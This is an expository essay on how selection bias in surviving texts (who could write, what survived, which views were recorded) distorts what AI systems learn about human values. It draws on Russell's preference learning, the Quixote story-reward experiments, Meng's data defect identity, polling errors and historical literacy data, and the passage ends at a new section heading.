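# Selection biases in the written record as evidence about human values for AI

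## Background: learning human values from text

Value learning is artificial intelligence research on how a machine can find out what people want. A machine can watch people act, ask them questions, collect their ratings or read what they have written. The written record is all the surviving text by people, from inscriptions and letters to web pages. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get much of their information about human values from it.

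The written record is an unrepresentative sample of what people have valued. Many people never wrote anything, some matters seemed too obvious or too dangerous to write down, and much of what people did write has been lost. Statisticians call it selection bias when the chance of observing something is related to what they want to measure. An AI that learns human values from this record may learn the values of those who wrote and whose writing survived.

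One argument for using text anyway is that goals are hard to write down. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press statement on work by the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, gives the example of a robot that must fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest and cheapest way is to rob the pharmacy. A person would know to wait in line and pay, but the robot would need to be told, and there is no end to instructions of that sort. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) considered it intractable to encode a full set of values by hand for anything as complex as the real world. Showing the machine what to do is also slow. Harrison argued in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that giving a machine values this way would take a great many demonstrations, whereas stories are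 plentiful.

### Russell's general prior

The best-known argument for a machine that learns its goals is in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which sets out three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The method behind the third principle is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour; the inverse starts from behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. In the Bayesian version the machine begins with a prior, a spread of probabilities over the preferences a person might have, and revises it with each thing the person does:

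$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{preference}) \times P(\text{preference})$$

In Russell's example, an airline passenger named Harriet accepts a window seat without checking the seat map. If she had cared much about getting an aisle seat, she would probably have looked, so the machine assigns a higher probability to her being indifferent or liking the window.

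In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell observed that people learn about one another from novels, which show characters' choices and sometimes the reasons for them. He suggested that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from such reading, then refine it for each individual as they learn, for example, that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump. He was optimistic about the supply of suitable text, noting in a short essay for the website Edge that most of what people have written concerns human actions and, crucially, our attitudes to them. *Human Compatible* adds that even the dullest Sumerian and Egyptian accounts of copper traded for barley show something of what people wanted.

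How much a bad prior matters depends on how much evidence follows it. Suppose each choice a person makes is three times as likely if they have a certain preference as if they do not. A machine that gave the preference a prior probability of one in ten would reach even odds after two such choices. If the books had led it to start at one in a thousand, it would need seven. If the prior were zero, no amount of behaviour would change it, because zero times anything is zero. In Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the result that such a machine will not leave people worse off holds only under assumptions about the bias of its prior and about its support, meaning the range of preferences it treats as possible.

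Russell knows that the written record is unreliable, containing propaganda, fiction, the ravings of lunatics and the pronouncements of politicians. *Human Compatible* advises interpreting every communication as a move in a game and never simply as a statement of fact. This is a decent way for a machine to handle people who wrote something false, but it helps much less with people who wrote nothing.

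### Quixote: rewards from stories

Riedl and Harrison proposed something narrower and built it. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) summarises their 2016 hypothesis that stories necessarily reflect the culture they come from and so tacitly contain its values. Riedl wrote that humanity has no user manual but does have the collected fiction of its societies, in which protagonists act out local values in everything from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. A machine that could understand the stories could recover these values even though storytellers rarely state them.

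Their system, Quixote, turns stories into rewards. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested it in Robbery World, a simulated bank with a robber named John, a teller named Sally, some police and 97 possible actions. The procedure went like this:

1. Crowd workers wrote 60 short stories about how they thought a bank robbery would go, with one verb to a sentence and no pronouns.
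2. The program grouped sentences of similar meaning into events, threw out any sentence that fitted no group, and learned the orders in which the events can occur. This gave about 350,000 possible plots, mostly reshufflings of one another.
3. It compared each event with each action available in the simulation by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring how closely they pointed the same way. A score above a set threshold counted as a match. Events without a match dropped out of the plots.
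4. It merged the remaining plots into a branching tree. An action that moved the agent along a branch earned 2 points, weighted by the quality of the match, and every other action cost 1.
5. The agent then learned by trial and error to collect as many points as it could.

The comparison runs show why the stories helped. When the only reward was for reaching an ending, the agent had the police arrive at once and arrest John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register and walked out without dealing with anybody. When the agent had the stories, and events were matched to actions by hand, it acted out a robbery that followed one of the plots.

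Automatic matching gave less consistent results. At a strict threshold of 0.8, only three plots remained, and the police were missing from the scenario because the program found no police action similar enough to the police events. At a loose threshold of 0.6, there were 2,936 plots, and the agent earned credit for many different events by having John show Sally his gun.

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Harrison and Riedl checked whether the agent's actions matched a plot, which tests whether it had learned how people tell a story about a robbery but not whether it had learned what they think of robbery. The sample story they print ends with John's arrest and conviction, arguably the part that conveys its values. At the 0.8 threshold, a filter that was not designed with morals in mind removed the arrest. The stories were also written to order, so the researchers did not have to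 consider how stories enter the written record.

Other researchers doubted that stories hold enough detail. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach* gives the example of driving a car, which stories may not describe closely enough for a machine to copy. Work on learning from stories continued nonetheless. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) described what stories supply as "a prior for value aligned agents", which is close to Russell's idea, and *Story Shaping* (2023) used stories to reward an agent for how it carries out a task as well as for finishing it. Riedl saw a larger obstacle early. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, he called hand-picked collections of stories a bottleneck, thought machines would have to learn from the stories on the internet, and asked who decides what the machine reads.

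### Pretraining and post-training

Language models got around the bottleneck by learning from a very large and varied body of text. Developers build them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model has to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text from the ones before it, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. Nobody labels the text for values, but a model that has to continue a sentence about a man whose friend broke a promise will predict better if it gives "hurt" a higher probability than "grateful". Over billions of sentences, the numbers come to encode much of what people approve of and resent. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice.

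Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. People or other models also rate the answers it gives, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely.

How much each stage contributes to a model's values is debatable. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* argues that pretraining contributes more than people usually credit, because the model absorbs values from the textual record and post-training selects among them. The essay's evidence includes a study of thousands of human decisions in strategic games. Base models predicted people's behaviour better than post-trained models by nearly ten to one in games that ran over several rounds, but post-trained models did better in one-round games. These results are consistent with pretraining preserving a wide range of human conduct and post-training narrowing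 it, though they come from a single study of games. The essay also considers what it calls a deeper objection, that a system able to imitate any set of values is not thereby bound by any of them.

The essay's claim that models "inherit all of us" is awkward when the models learn from the written record. What they inherit depends on the makeup of the training text, as the essay acknowledges elsewhere, and that text includes only the people who got into it. If post-training mainly selects among what is already there, it will have trouble supplying a view that the text barely contained. Raters add some new evidence about what people want, but they are a far smaller sample.

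### Values, preferences and opinions

Writers on AI often use "values" and "preferences" as if they meant the same thing. In ordinary speech, Russell says, values are what a person relies on to settle a moral dilemma, while in economics and AI, value means roughly utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". He prefers to talk of preferences to keep morality out of it, and defines them by a thought experiment. If you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, you could say which life you would rather have, or that you did not mind. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an article for Noema magazine, Gardels reports Russell's insistence that nobody he knows in the field plans to install a single set of values in a machine. The aim is to have a separate predictive model for each person on Earth.

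An opinion is smaller than either: a judgement on a particular question, of the kind a survey collects.

Text shows opinions most directly, because people state them. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a forum post declaring that taxes are dumb. A model trained on millions of posts like this learns a lot about how people talk about tax, even though the post contains no moral philosophy.

Preferences are harder to learn from text. They show only where a text reports a choice or a wish, and even then the reader has to infer the motive behind it. Russell describes an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children to go to university. He wants them to be educated, but a reader could not learn this from a court record that mentions only the bribes. Hardly any document records a choice between whole lives.

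People's values show in their writing mainly through the reasons they give. The Cosmos Institute points out that an excuse concedes a standard while claiming an exception to it. A letter full of excuses can therefore show what standards the writer expected the reader to accept, even if it never names them. It is harder to tell from the letter whether the writer privately held those standards.

### From a held value to a token

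Whichever of the three a machine is after, it has to travel the same road to reach the training text. Someone holds a view. Before a model can read a token of it:

1. The person must be able to write, or have someone who will write for them.
2. They must find the matter worth writing about. Riedl admitted that this already distorts stories: a newspaper reports what sets one bank robbery apart from the others and leaves out what they all have in common.
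3. They must dare to say it.
4. The text must survive.
5. Someone must digitise it.
6. It must pass the filters that developers apply when they choose training text.

A laundress in 1840 who finds her employer's charity humiliating may not be able to write. If she can, she may think the feeling too ordinary to record, or fear losing her place if her employer finds the letter. If she sends it, her sister may burn it after reading. An archive that receives it may never scan it, and a filter built to remove garbled text may discard the scan because the software misread her handwriting. The employer's printed report on the same charity is much more likely to get through these steps. For a forum post written last week, preservation and digitization are nearly automatic, and most of the risk lies in the other steps.

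The chance that a given person's view ends up in the text a learner reads is its inclusion probability, and it is the product of the chances at each step, each taken among the views that got through the steps before:

$$\pi = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

A view's chances of passing each step into the surviving text multiply, so modest disadvantages compound into a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that two views are equally common in a population but one has 80 per cent of the other's chance at every step. After six steps it has 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of the other's chance, and a reader of the surviving text would see the other view nearly four times as often.

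The worry about learning values from text can then be put as a short argument.

- Premise 1: The text that reaches a learner is skewed, because at some of these steps the chance of getting through depends on what the person values.
- Premise 2: A machine that learns values from text reproduces the skew.
- Conclusion: The values it learns are skewed.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but either could fail. The first requires that people missing from the record tended to think differently from those who wrote it. If laundresses and their employers agreed about charity, for example, the employers' reports would represent both. The first premise would also fail if the distortions at different steps cancelled out. The second fails for a machine that reads as Russell recommends, asking who wrote a text and why, and allowing for those who could not have written it. It might also fail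 for language models if post-training made them more representative of the whole population, which only tests on actual models can settle.

Russell's scheme has a further defence, since evidence about an individual can eventually outweigh a poor prior. But this works only if the machine can observe that individual. Someone who never uses the machine supplies very little such evidence, and the laundress can supply none.

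## How selection distorts an estimate

A skewed record can still give nearly the right answer, so it matters how large the error is and what it depends on. In an invented example, a village of 1,000 people disagrees about whether to enclose its common, which means dividing the shared grazing land into private fields. Two hundred villagers can write, and 70 per cent of them favour enclosure. Of the 800 who cannot write, 20 per cent favour it. Half of the literate villagers leave a text giving their opinion, and ten of those who cannot write dictate a petition to someone who can.

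| Villagers | People | For enclosure | Texts left | Texts for enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literate | 200 | 140 | 100 | 70 |
| Others | 800 | 160 | 10 | 2 |
| Whole village | 1,000 | 300 | 110 | 72 |

True support is 30 per cent, but a historian who had only the texts would count 72 of 110 in favour and estimate support at 65 per cent.

The estimate is wrong because supporters were more likely than opponents to leave a text. Of the 300 supporters, 72 (24 per cent) left one, compared with 38 of the 700 opponents (about 5 per cent). These percentages are the two sides' average inclusion probabilities, and selection bias is the error that comes from the difference between them. It arose even though nobody in the village lied or burned a letter. If both sides had left texts at the same rate, whether 5 or 24 per cent, about 30 per cent of the texts would have come from supporters.

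### Biased for whom

Whether 65 per cent is a bad estimate depends on what the historian wants to estimate. It is 35 points too high for the whole village. It is about 5 points too low for the literate villagers alone, because the record also includes ten petitioners. It is exactly right for the surviving texts. A record is therefore biased only in relation to a target population, the people whose values someone wants to know.

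Linguists ran into this problem when they began to build corpora, the large collections of text they use to study a language. In a 1993 paper excerpted in *Corpus representativeness and balance*, Douglas Biber complained that compilers often gathered texts without first defining a population, so nobody could judge whether the texts represented it. The Brown corpus, an early American collection, did have a defined population, which was everything published in English in the United States in 1961. Its compilers drew their sample from the holdings of a university library and the Providence Athenaeum. Even a perfect sample of that population would have reflected what publishers chose to print and been a poor guide to what Americans thought. Which people an AI's picture of human values should cover is a moral and political question, and the arithmetic applies whatever the answer.

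### Meng's identity

Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) that the error of a simple count like the historian's is always the product of three quantities.

Give each villager two numbers. *G* is 1 for a supporter of enclosure and 0 for an opponent. *R* is 1 for a villager who appears in the record and 0 for one who does not. The average of *G* over the whole village is the true level of support, 0.30. The average of *R* is *f*, the share of people on record, which is 0.11. The product *RG* is 1 only for supporters on record, and its average is 72/1,000, or 0.072. The historian's estimate is the share of supporters among people on record, 0.072/0.11. Writing a bar for an average, with *n* for the people on record and *N* for everyone, the error is

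$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\overline{RG}}{f} - \bar{G}_N = \frac{\overline{RG} - f\,\bar{G}_N}{f}$$

The numerator of the last fraction is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which is how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. If writing had nothing to do with opinion, supporters on record would make up 0.11 × 0.30 = 0.033 of the village. They actually make up 0.072, so the covariance is 0.039. Dividing that by 0.11 gives an error of 0.355, the same 35 points as before.

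A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no quantity such as *R* is √(*f*(1−*f*)). Putting that in and cancelling gives Meng's identity:

$$\bar{G}_n - \bar{G}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

The correlation ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly holding the view is associated with appearing in the record. The square root is zero when everyone is on record and grows without limit as the share of people on record approaches zero. The standard deviation of the view, σ, measures how much people disagree. If the whole village agreed, σ would be zero, and a single text would be enough to learn the village's view.

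In the village, scarcity is √(0.89/0.11), or 2.84, and σ is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.458. An error of 0.355 therefore implies a correlation ρ of 0.355/(2.84 × 0.458), or about 0.27. The highest ρ could have been is 0.54, if supporters had written all 110 texts, so the village's record is about halfway to the worst possible, even though 0.27 would be a modest correlation by the usual standards of social science.

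The identity holds however the texts came to exist, because it only rearranges the definition of the error. It is hard to apply, though, because everyone in a record has an *R* of 1, so the record contains no direct evidence about how *R* varies with opinion. Meng advises finding the correlation in a similar case where the truth later became known, as it does after an election. Elections can't provide that check for most of what people valued in 1840, because they didn't vote on it.

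### Ignorable and non-ignorable selection

The village is a favorable case because opinion is related to appearing in the record only because literacy is related to both. Among literate villagers, half of the supporters and half of the opponents wrote. Among the rest, one in eighty on each side sent a petition.

Statisticians call selection of this kind ignorable. It depends on known traits, here literacy, and once those are fixed it does not depend further on the view. *Survey data integration for distribution function and quantile estimation* gives the formal condition, which in the notation used for the village, with *X* for the known traits, is

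$$P(R=1 \mid X, G) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

The word "ignorable" is unfortunate, since ignorable selection caused the 35-point error above. It comes from Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing and still draw correct conclusions from what is left. An analyst who ignores the process in Rubin's sense must still use the known traits. Someone who knew how many villagers were literate could correct the historian's figure by weighting the two groups.

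Now suppose the landlord is known to evict people who speak against enclosure. The literate still leave 100 texts, but 85 come from supporters and 15 from opponents. An estimate based on these texts would put support among the literate at 85 per cent, when the true figure is 70. Knowing who was literate is no longer enough to correct the overall estimate, because the record now misrepresents the literate as well. Selection is non-ignorable when it depends on the view itself, even among people with the same known traits.

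These two kinds correspond to three classes of missing data that descend from Rubin's work. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains them with a weighing scale:

- Data are missing completely at random when every value has the same chance of being lost, as when the scale's battery dies. A fire that burned village letters without regard to their authors or contents would do the same.
- Data are missing at random when the chance is equal only within groups that the analyst can identify, for instance if the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and someone noted the surface. The original village belongs here, even though a literate person was forty times as likely as anyone else to leave a text.
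- Data are missing not at random when the chance still varies for reasons the analyst does not know, which may include the missing value itself. The scale might fail more often under heavy objects. In opinion research, people with weak opinions may be less inclined to answer.

Only the first two classes are ignorable. Rubin added a condition for Bayesian learners, which include the preference-learning machine in Russell's scheme. The unknowns that govern what goes missing must be distinct from those the learner is trying to estimate, which means roughly that knowing how the gaps arose would reveal nothing more about what people want. The silence in the landlord's village also violates this condition, because a learner who knew about the evictions could treat the lack of letters as some evidence of opposition.

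Whether selection is ignorable also depends on what the analyst knows. If nobody had recorded which villagers could write, selection in the first village would be non-ignorable, even though the texts were the same. This is a problem for anyone learning from web pages, which often carry no reliable information about their authors' age, class or schooling.

Most corrections in survey research assume the easier case. According to a 2025 post in the *Survey Statistics* series, weighting and related methods assume that response is independent of the answer within each group. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, states that ordinary weighting does not deal with the harder case, in which response depends on the answer even within a group.

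Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination suggest that the harder case is common. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three American surveys from 2021 with official counts of first doses. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses a wave and weighted them by education, race, age and sex, but in May it still overestimated uptake by 14 percentage points. If those traits had accounted for who answered, the weighting should have removed most of the error. Bradley and colleagues suspected that political partisanship partly explained it, since other research had linked partisanship both to getting vaccinated and to answering surveys. If so, the selection might have become ignorable once the analysts knew each person's party, but they would have had to realize that they needed to ask about it.

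### Why more text does not help

A larger record can be as biased as a smaller one, even though scarcity shrinks as *f* grows. Suppose another 110 texts turn up in the village by the same routes. The record now covers all 200 literate people, 140 of them in favour, and 20 petitioners, four of them in favour. The total is 144 of 220, still 65 per cent. Scarcity has fallen from 2.84 to 1.88, but the correlation has risen from 0.27 to 0.41, and the two changes cancel exactly. Adding 90 petitions from people who could not write to the original 110 texts instead would have reduced the error. If those petitioners had split like the rest of their group, with 18 in favour and 72 against, the record would stand at 90 of 200, or 45 per cent.

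A larger sample makes the historian more confident. A common rule of thumb for the margin of error is one divided by the square root of the sample size. For 110 texts, that is almost 10 points. For 110,000 texts from a district of a million people with the same habits, it is 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 65 per cent. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

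To put a price on the bias, Meng calculates an effective sample size, the number of people drawn by lot who would give an equally large error on average. To a close approximation it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

For the village this comes to 1.7, so the historian would have done about as well by asking two villagers chosen at random as by using the 110 texts.

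Meng applied the calculation to the American presidential election of 2016, which most polls predicted Hillary Clinton would win. To find the correlation, Meng compared a large online survey of 64,600 people with the actual result in each state, using the respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. The correlation averaged close to zero for Clinton's supporters and about −0.005 for Donald Trump's, meaning that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to take part. Meng then made a very rough guess that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign had together collected answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, or some 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, those answers were only as informative as a random sample of about 400 people. The margin of error was 5 points, compared with the 0.06 points expected from a random sample of 2.3 million.

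This correlation reflects a difference in behaviour that hardly anyone would notice. In an evenly divided country, it would mean that 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters answered a poll and 1.05 per cent of everyone else did. The result also depends on the target population. If the target is the 137 million people who voted instead of the 232 million who could have, and the gap in response stays the same, the 2.3 million answers are equivalent to a random sample of about 1,156.

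The damage also grows with the population. The error divided by the typical error of a random sample of the same size is ρ√(*N*−1), which does not depend on the sample size. In the state results, Meng found that the more people voted in a state, the more standard errors separated the survey's estimate from Trump's real share. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 and found a correlation of −0.0030 for Trump's voters. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 19 would, and the 88 in Wyoming matched a random sample of 17. These numbers are close because the survey had reached a similar fraction of each state. Chooi also used the 2016 correlation to adjust the 2024 estimates, which cut their typical error from 13 points to 5. So the correlation can be stable enough to reuse, at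 least between two elections with the same candidate and much the same survey.

A record that covers most of a population can be more accurate than a small survey, even if its selection is more biased. Meng compared a 1 per cent survey in which 60 per cent of people respond with administrative records covering 80 per cent of the population. The administrative records are more accurate unless their correlation between being included and the quantity being measured is more than about 26 times the survey's. That advantage depends on the 80 per cent coverage, and the written record covers a far smaller share of the people who have lived.

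*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the same identity to training machine-learning systems, and warns that extra data cannot make up for poor quality when the sampling is biased. For a developer who wants a model to learn what people value, adding another trillion words from the sort of people who already write a lot would be like adding the village's second batch of 110 texts.

### Words and people

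So far we have assumed that each villager leaves at most one text and that each text counts once. Real corpora don't fit these assumptions. Developers measure them in words or tokens, even though the population being studied is made up of people.

Suppose that 109 of the village's 110 texts run to 500 words and the last is a pamphlet of 100,000 words by a squire who favours enclosure. The record is still 65 per cent in favour if we count people, but 88 per cent in favour if we count words. If an opponent had written the pamphlet and the squire had written only 500 words, the figure by words would be 23 per cent. One long text can therefore turn a large majority in favour into a large majority against. A language model in pretraining learns from each token, so unless the developers adjust for length, it trains on more text from the pamphlet than from all the petitions combined.

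Meng has a version of the identity for surveys that give some answers more weight than others, and it fits this case if a person's weight is the number of words they left:

$$\text{error} = \tilde{\rho} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f+CV^2}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

The correlation is now between holding the view and how many words a person has in the record. *CV* is the standard deviation of words per writer divided by the mean, and it is zero if everyone writes the same amount. With the squire's pamphlet, *CV*² is about 45, and the square root rises from 2.8 to 20. An estimate from a very uneven record can therefore be badly wrong even if how much people write is only weakly correlated with their opinion.

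Counting texts instead of words does not solve the problem, because three hundred people may sign one petition and one man may write fifty letters. Atkins, Clear and Ostler, in a 1992 paper also excerpted in *Corpus representativeness and balance*, found no obvious unit for sampling a language, whether words, sentences or whole texts. They also separated the language people produce from the language they receive. A corpus built to match what people read gives enormous weight to a few journalists and authors. One built to match what people produce would have to consist largely of conversation, because much of the population rarely writes anything long. Neither corpus counts each person equally. Linguists had no particular reason to want that, but someone estimating how many people hold a value does.

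### Noise and lies

Two other errors are easy to confuse with selection bias. The first is random noise, the error that chance leaves even in a fair sample. If the historian drew 110 villagers by lot and asked them, the answer would usually fall between 22 and 38 per cent. A second draw might miss in the other direction, and a larger one would probably miss by less. As *Modern Polling* explains, as a random sample grows, it comes to resemble the population in every respect, including those nobody measured. The record's 65 per cent is more than eight standard errors from the truth, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation.

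Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* that the margin of error pollsters publish covers only noise. Their alternative allows for not knowing how nonrespondents would have answered. According to Chooi, it turned one poll's margin of about 3 points into about 49, which suggests the poll can settle very little without assumptions about nonrespondents. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of vaccination with a benchmark, and 29 missed it by more than their confidence intervals allowed. At the usual 95 per cent level, noise alone would have caused about two to miss.

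Misreporting happens when a person's recorded view is not the one they hold. A villager who opposes enclosure but writes nothing for fear of eviction adds to selection bias. If the same villager wrote a letter praising enclosure to please the landlord, the letter would misreport their view. Getting every villager to write would eliminate selection bias but leave the flattering letters false, so the two problems need different remedies. Meng's identity, on its plain reading, applies only where the recorded views can be trusted, and Meng regards false answers as a much harder problem.

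Nonresponse and misreporting can produce the same error in a survey. Polls may have undercounted Trump supporters because they declined to answer, or because some answered but hid their choice (the "shy Trump supporter" hypothesis). An election result shows the total error but not how much came from each. The vaccine surveys have the same problem. Bradley and colleagues define their correlation to capture bias from any source, so it also includes error from people who falsely claimed to be vaccinated.

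## Who writes: literacy, language and volume

In the invented village, one person in five could write, which probably made it more literate than most real places before 1700. The classicist William Harris concluded in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that little more than 10 per cent of people in the Greek and Roman world could read and write. His reasons included the lack of public schools and of technical means for spreading text, according to Kolb's *Literacy in Ancient Everyday Life*. Few scholars have challenged his central argument, according to the Society for Classical Studies' *Ancient Illiteracy*. They disagree mostly about what should count as literacy. Greg Woolf would call people literate if they could use written signs for their own needs. A good many people could do that, but only a tiny minority could compose the kinds of works that classicists usually read.

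### Counting signatures

Much of the evidence for literacy before modern censuses comes from signatures. Historians take a document that people of many ranks had to endorse, such as a lease, an oath or a marriage register, and count how many signed their names and how many made a mark. Kolb reports that in Sabine Hübner's count of leases from Roman Egypt, a third or more of the men could sign, but hardly any of the landowning women could. Hübner estimates that probably no more than 5 per cent of all Egyptian women could write.

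Literacy in medieval Europe is harder to measure because few documents of this kind survive in bulk and contemporaries used the word "literate" differently. Michael Clanchy explained in *From Memory to Written Record* (1979) that *litteratus* meant someone who knew Latin, so a merchant who kept his accounts in French might not have qualified. In *Literacy and the Social Order* (1980), David Cressy worked backwards from later signatures and guessed that about 10 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women in England could sign in 1500. The French figures below come from Louis Maggiolo, a retired school official who in the 1870s had thousands of village teachers go through old marriage registers.

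| Place and date | Men able to sign | Women able to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Egypt, parties to leases | 33–39% | 0.3–1.2% |
| England, about 1500 (Cressy's guess) | 10% | 1% |
| England, 1640s | 30% | 10% |
| France, 1686–90 | 29% | 14% |
| France, 1786–90 | 47% | 27% |
| England and Wales, 1841 | 67% | 51% |

Literacy varied widely around these averages by class and region. Among witnesses in the church courts of the Norwich diocese between 1580 and 1700, Cressy found that 98 per cent of gentlemen, 65 per cent of yeomen (the better-off farmers) and 15 per cent of labourers could sign their names. Maggiolo found that the north-east of France was much more literate than the south and west.

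Signature rates tend to understate how many people could read and overstate how many could have left a text saying what they valued. English schools taught reading a year or two before writing, and many poor children left to work in between, able to read but not sign. Sweden is the extreme case, because a church law of 1686 required everyone to learn to read and the clergy examined households to enforce it. By the middle of the eighteenth century most Swedes could read, but far fewer could write. Signature rates also count people who could write their names and nothing else, whom Roman Egyptians called "slow writers". Few people at that level had the practice needed to compose a letter arguing for or against enclosing a common.

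### The world since 1820

The OECD's *How Was Life?* (2014) estimates that 12 per cent of the world's adults could read and write in 1820. By 1900 the figure was about a fifth. By 2024 it had risen to 88 per cent, according to UNESCO figures in UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. That leaves 739 million people aged 15 and over without basic literacy. The Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) reports that about 466 million of them are women. The literacy rate is 77 per cent in Central and Southern Asia and 69 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Light of Truth's *International Literacy Day*, which adds that ten countries account for more than half of the total.

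UNESCO's measure of literacy requires only that people report being able to read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, according to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates*. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Literacy Day, 8 September 2026* (2026) notes that four in ten children worldwide do not reach minimum proficiency in reading, so many people counted as literate may never write anything longer than a message.

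A simple formula shows how much the absence of non-writers can matter. If a share *w* of the population writes, everyone who writes is equally likely to be on record, and nobody else is, then

$$\text{error} = (1-w) \times (\text{support among writers} - \text{support among the rest})$$

In the village, 80 per cent could not write and the two groups were 50 points apart, so reading only the literate would have produced an error of 40 points, which the ten petitions reduced to 35. If 90 per cent cannot write, as in Harris's Rome, even a 10-point gap causes an error of 9 points. Among living adults worldwide, 12 per cent cannot write, so the error from this source cannot exceed 12 points, even if the two groups disagree completely. Illiteracy has therefore become a fairly small problem for the world as a whole, though in sub-Saharan Africa the limit is still 31 points.

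### What oral societies leave behind

The social psychologist Michael Varnum points out that for most of human history nobody was literate, and that even in societies with writing, the surviving text comes disproportionately from the educated elite (interview with Feltman in *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*).

The literary scholar Walter Ong argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that living without writing affects how people speak and think, as well as whether they leave documents. They can keep only what they remember, so they put their knowledge into proverbs, formulas and stories about striking characters, and repeat these often. Ong thought this kept their thinking close to practical situations. One of his examples comes from Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who showed peasants in Central Asia pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet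 and a log in the early 1930s and asked which did not belong. Schooled people removed the log because it is not a tool. Peasants who could not read often refused to remove anything, because the tools were no use without wood.

Ong also thought that oral societies drop whatever no longer fits the present. He took an example from Jack Goody and Ian Watt, about the Gonja of northern Ghana. Around 1900, British officials recorded that the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, each of whom ruled a division. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said that the founder had five sons. We know about the other two only from the British record. Values can be forgotten in the same way. If a literate society turns against duelling, the old pamphlets defending it remain, but an oral society may keep no evidence that earlier generations disagreed with it.

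The main objection to Ong is that he credited writing with effects that have other causes. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested this among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script, which people learn outside school. They could therefore compare Vai who could write but had no schooling with Vai who had been to school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) they reported that schooling, rather than literacy itself, accounted for most of the differences on tests of abstract reasoning. The anthropologist Ruth Finnegan found storytellers among the Limba of Sierra Leone who reflected on their language and their art with the detachment that Ong associated with writing.

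I find the objection persuasive about how people think, but it does not bring back any of the missing evidence.

If Scribner, Cole and Finnegan are right, the Limba and the Vai held views as varied and considered as anyone's, but an AI that learns only from text still misses them.

### Words that passed through other hands

People who could not write appear in the record, usually because an official, a scribe or a collector wrote for them. That writer influenced what was recorded.

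Scribes in Roman Egypt drafted standard documents with blanks for the client to fill in. Kolb describes Paul Schubert's study of these "windows", which appear, for example, in the certificates of sacrifice that people needed after an edict of the emperor Decius in 250. Curse tablets, the lead sheets on which people asked a god to harm an enemy, also followed set formulas, and some came ready-made with a gap for the name. Such a tablet is decent evidence that the client wanted someone to suffer, but poor evidence of how the client would have justified it, because the workshop supplied the wording.

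Court records are fuller. Between 1318 and 1325 Jacques Fournier, bishop of Pamiers, questioned villagers from the Pyrenees about heresy. Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie used his register in *Montaillou* (1975) to describe their views on sex, property and the afterlife. But the villagers spoke Occitan and the scribes wrote Latin. The bishop also chose the questions, and his witnesses knew that a wrong answer could send them to prison. In *Fiction in the Archives* (1987), Natalie Zemon Davis studied sixteenth-century French requests for royal pardon, which notaries helped to draft. A killer had to describe a killing the king could forgive, so the requests are full of sudden anger and self-defence. They are better evidence of what French people thought would excuse a killing than of why anyone killed.

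Folklorists also selected and edited their material. Several of the Grimm brothers' most important informants were educated young women from middle-class families, not the old peasants of popular legend. In the Grimms' first edition of 1812, Snow White's own mother tries to have her killed. Wilhelm Grimm later changed the mother to a stepmother, so anyone who uses the later editions to study German ideas of motherhood is also studying Wilhelm's.

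All of this is a form of misreporting, even where nobody meant to deceive.

### Languages on the web

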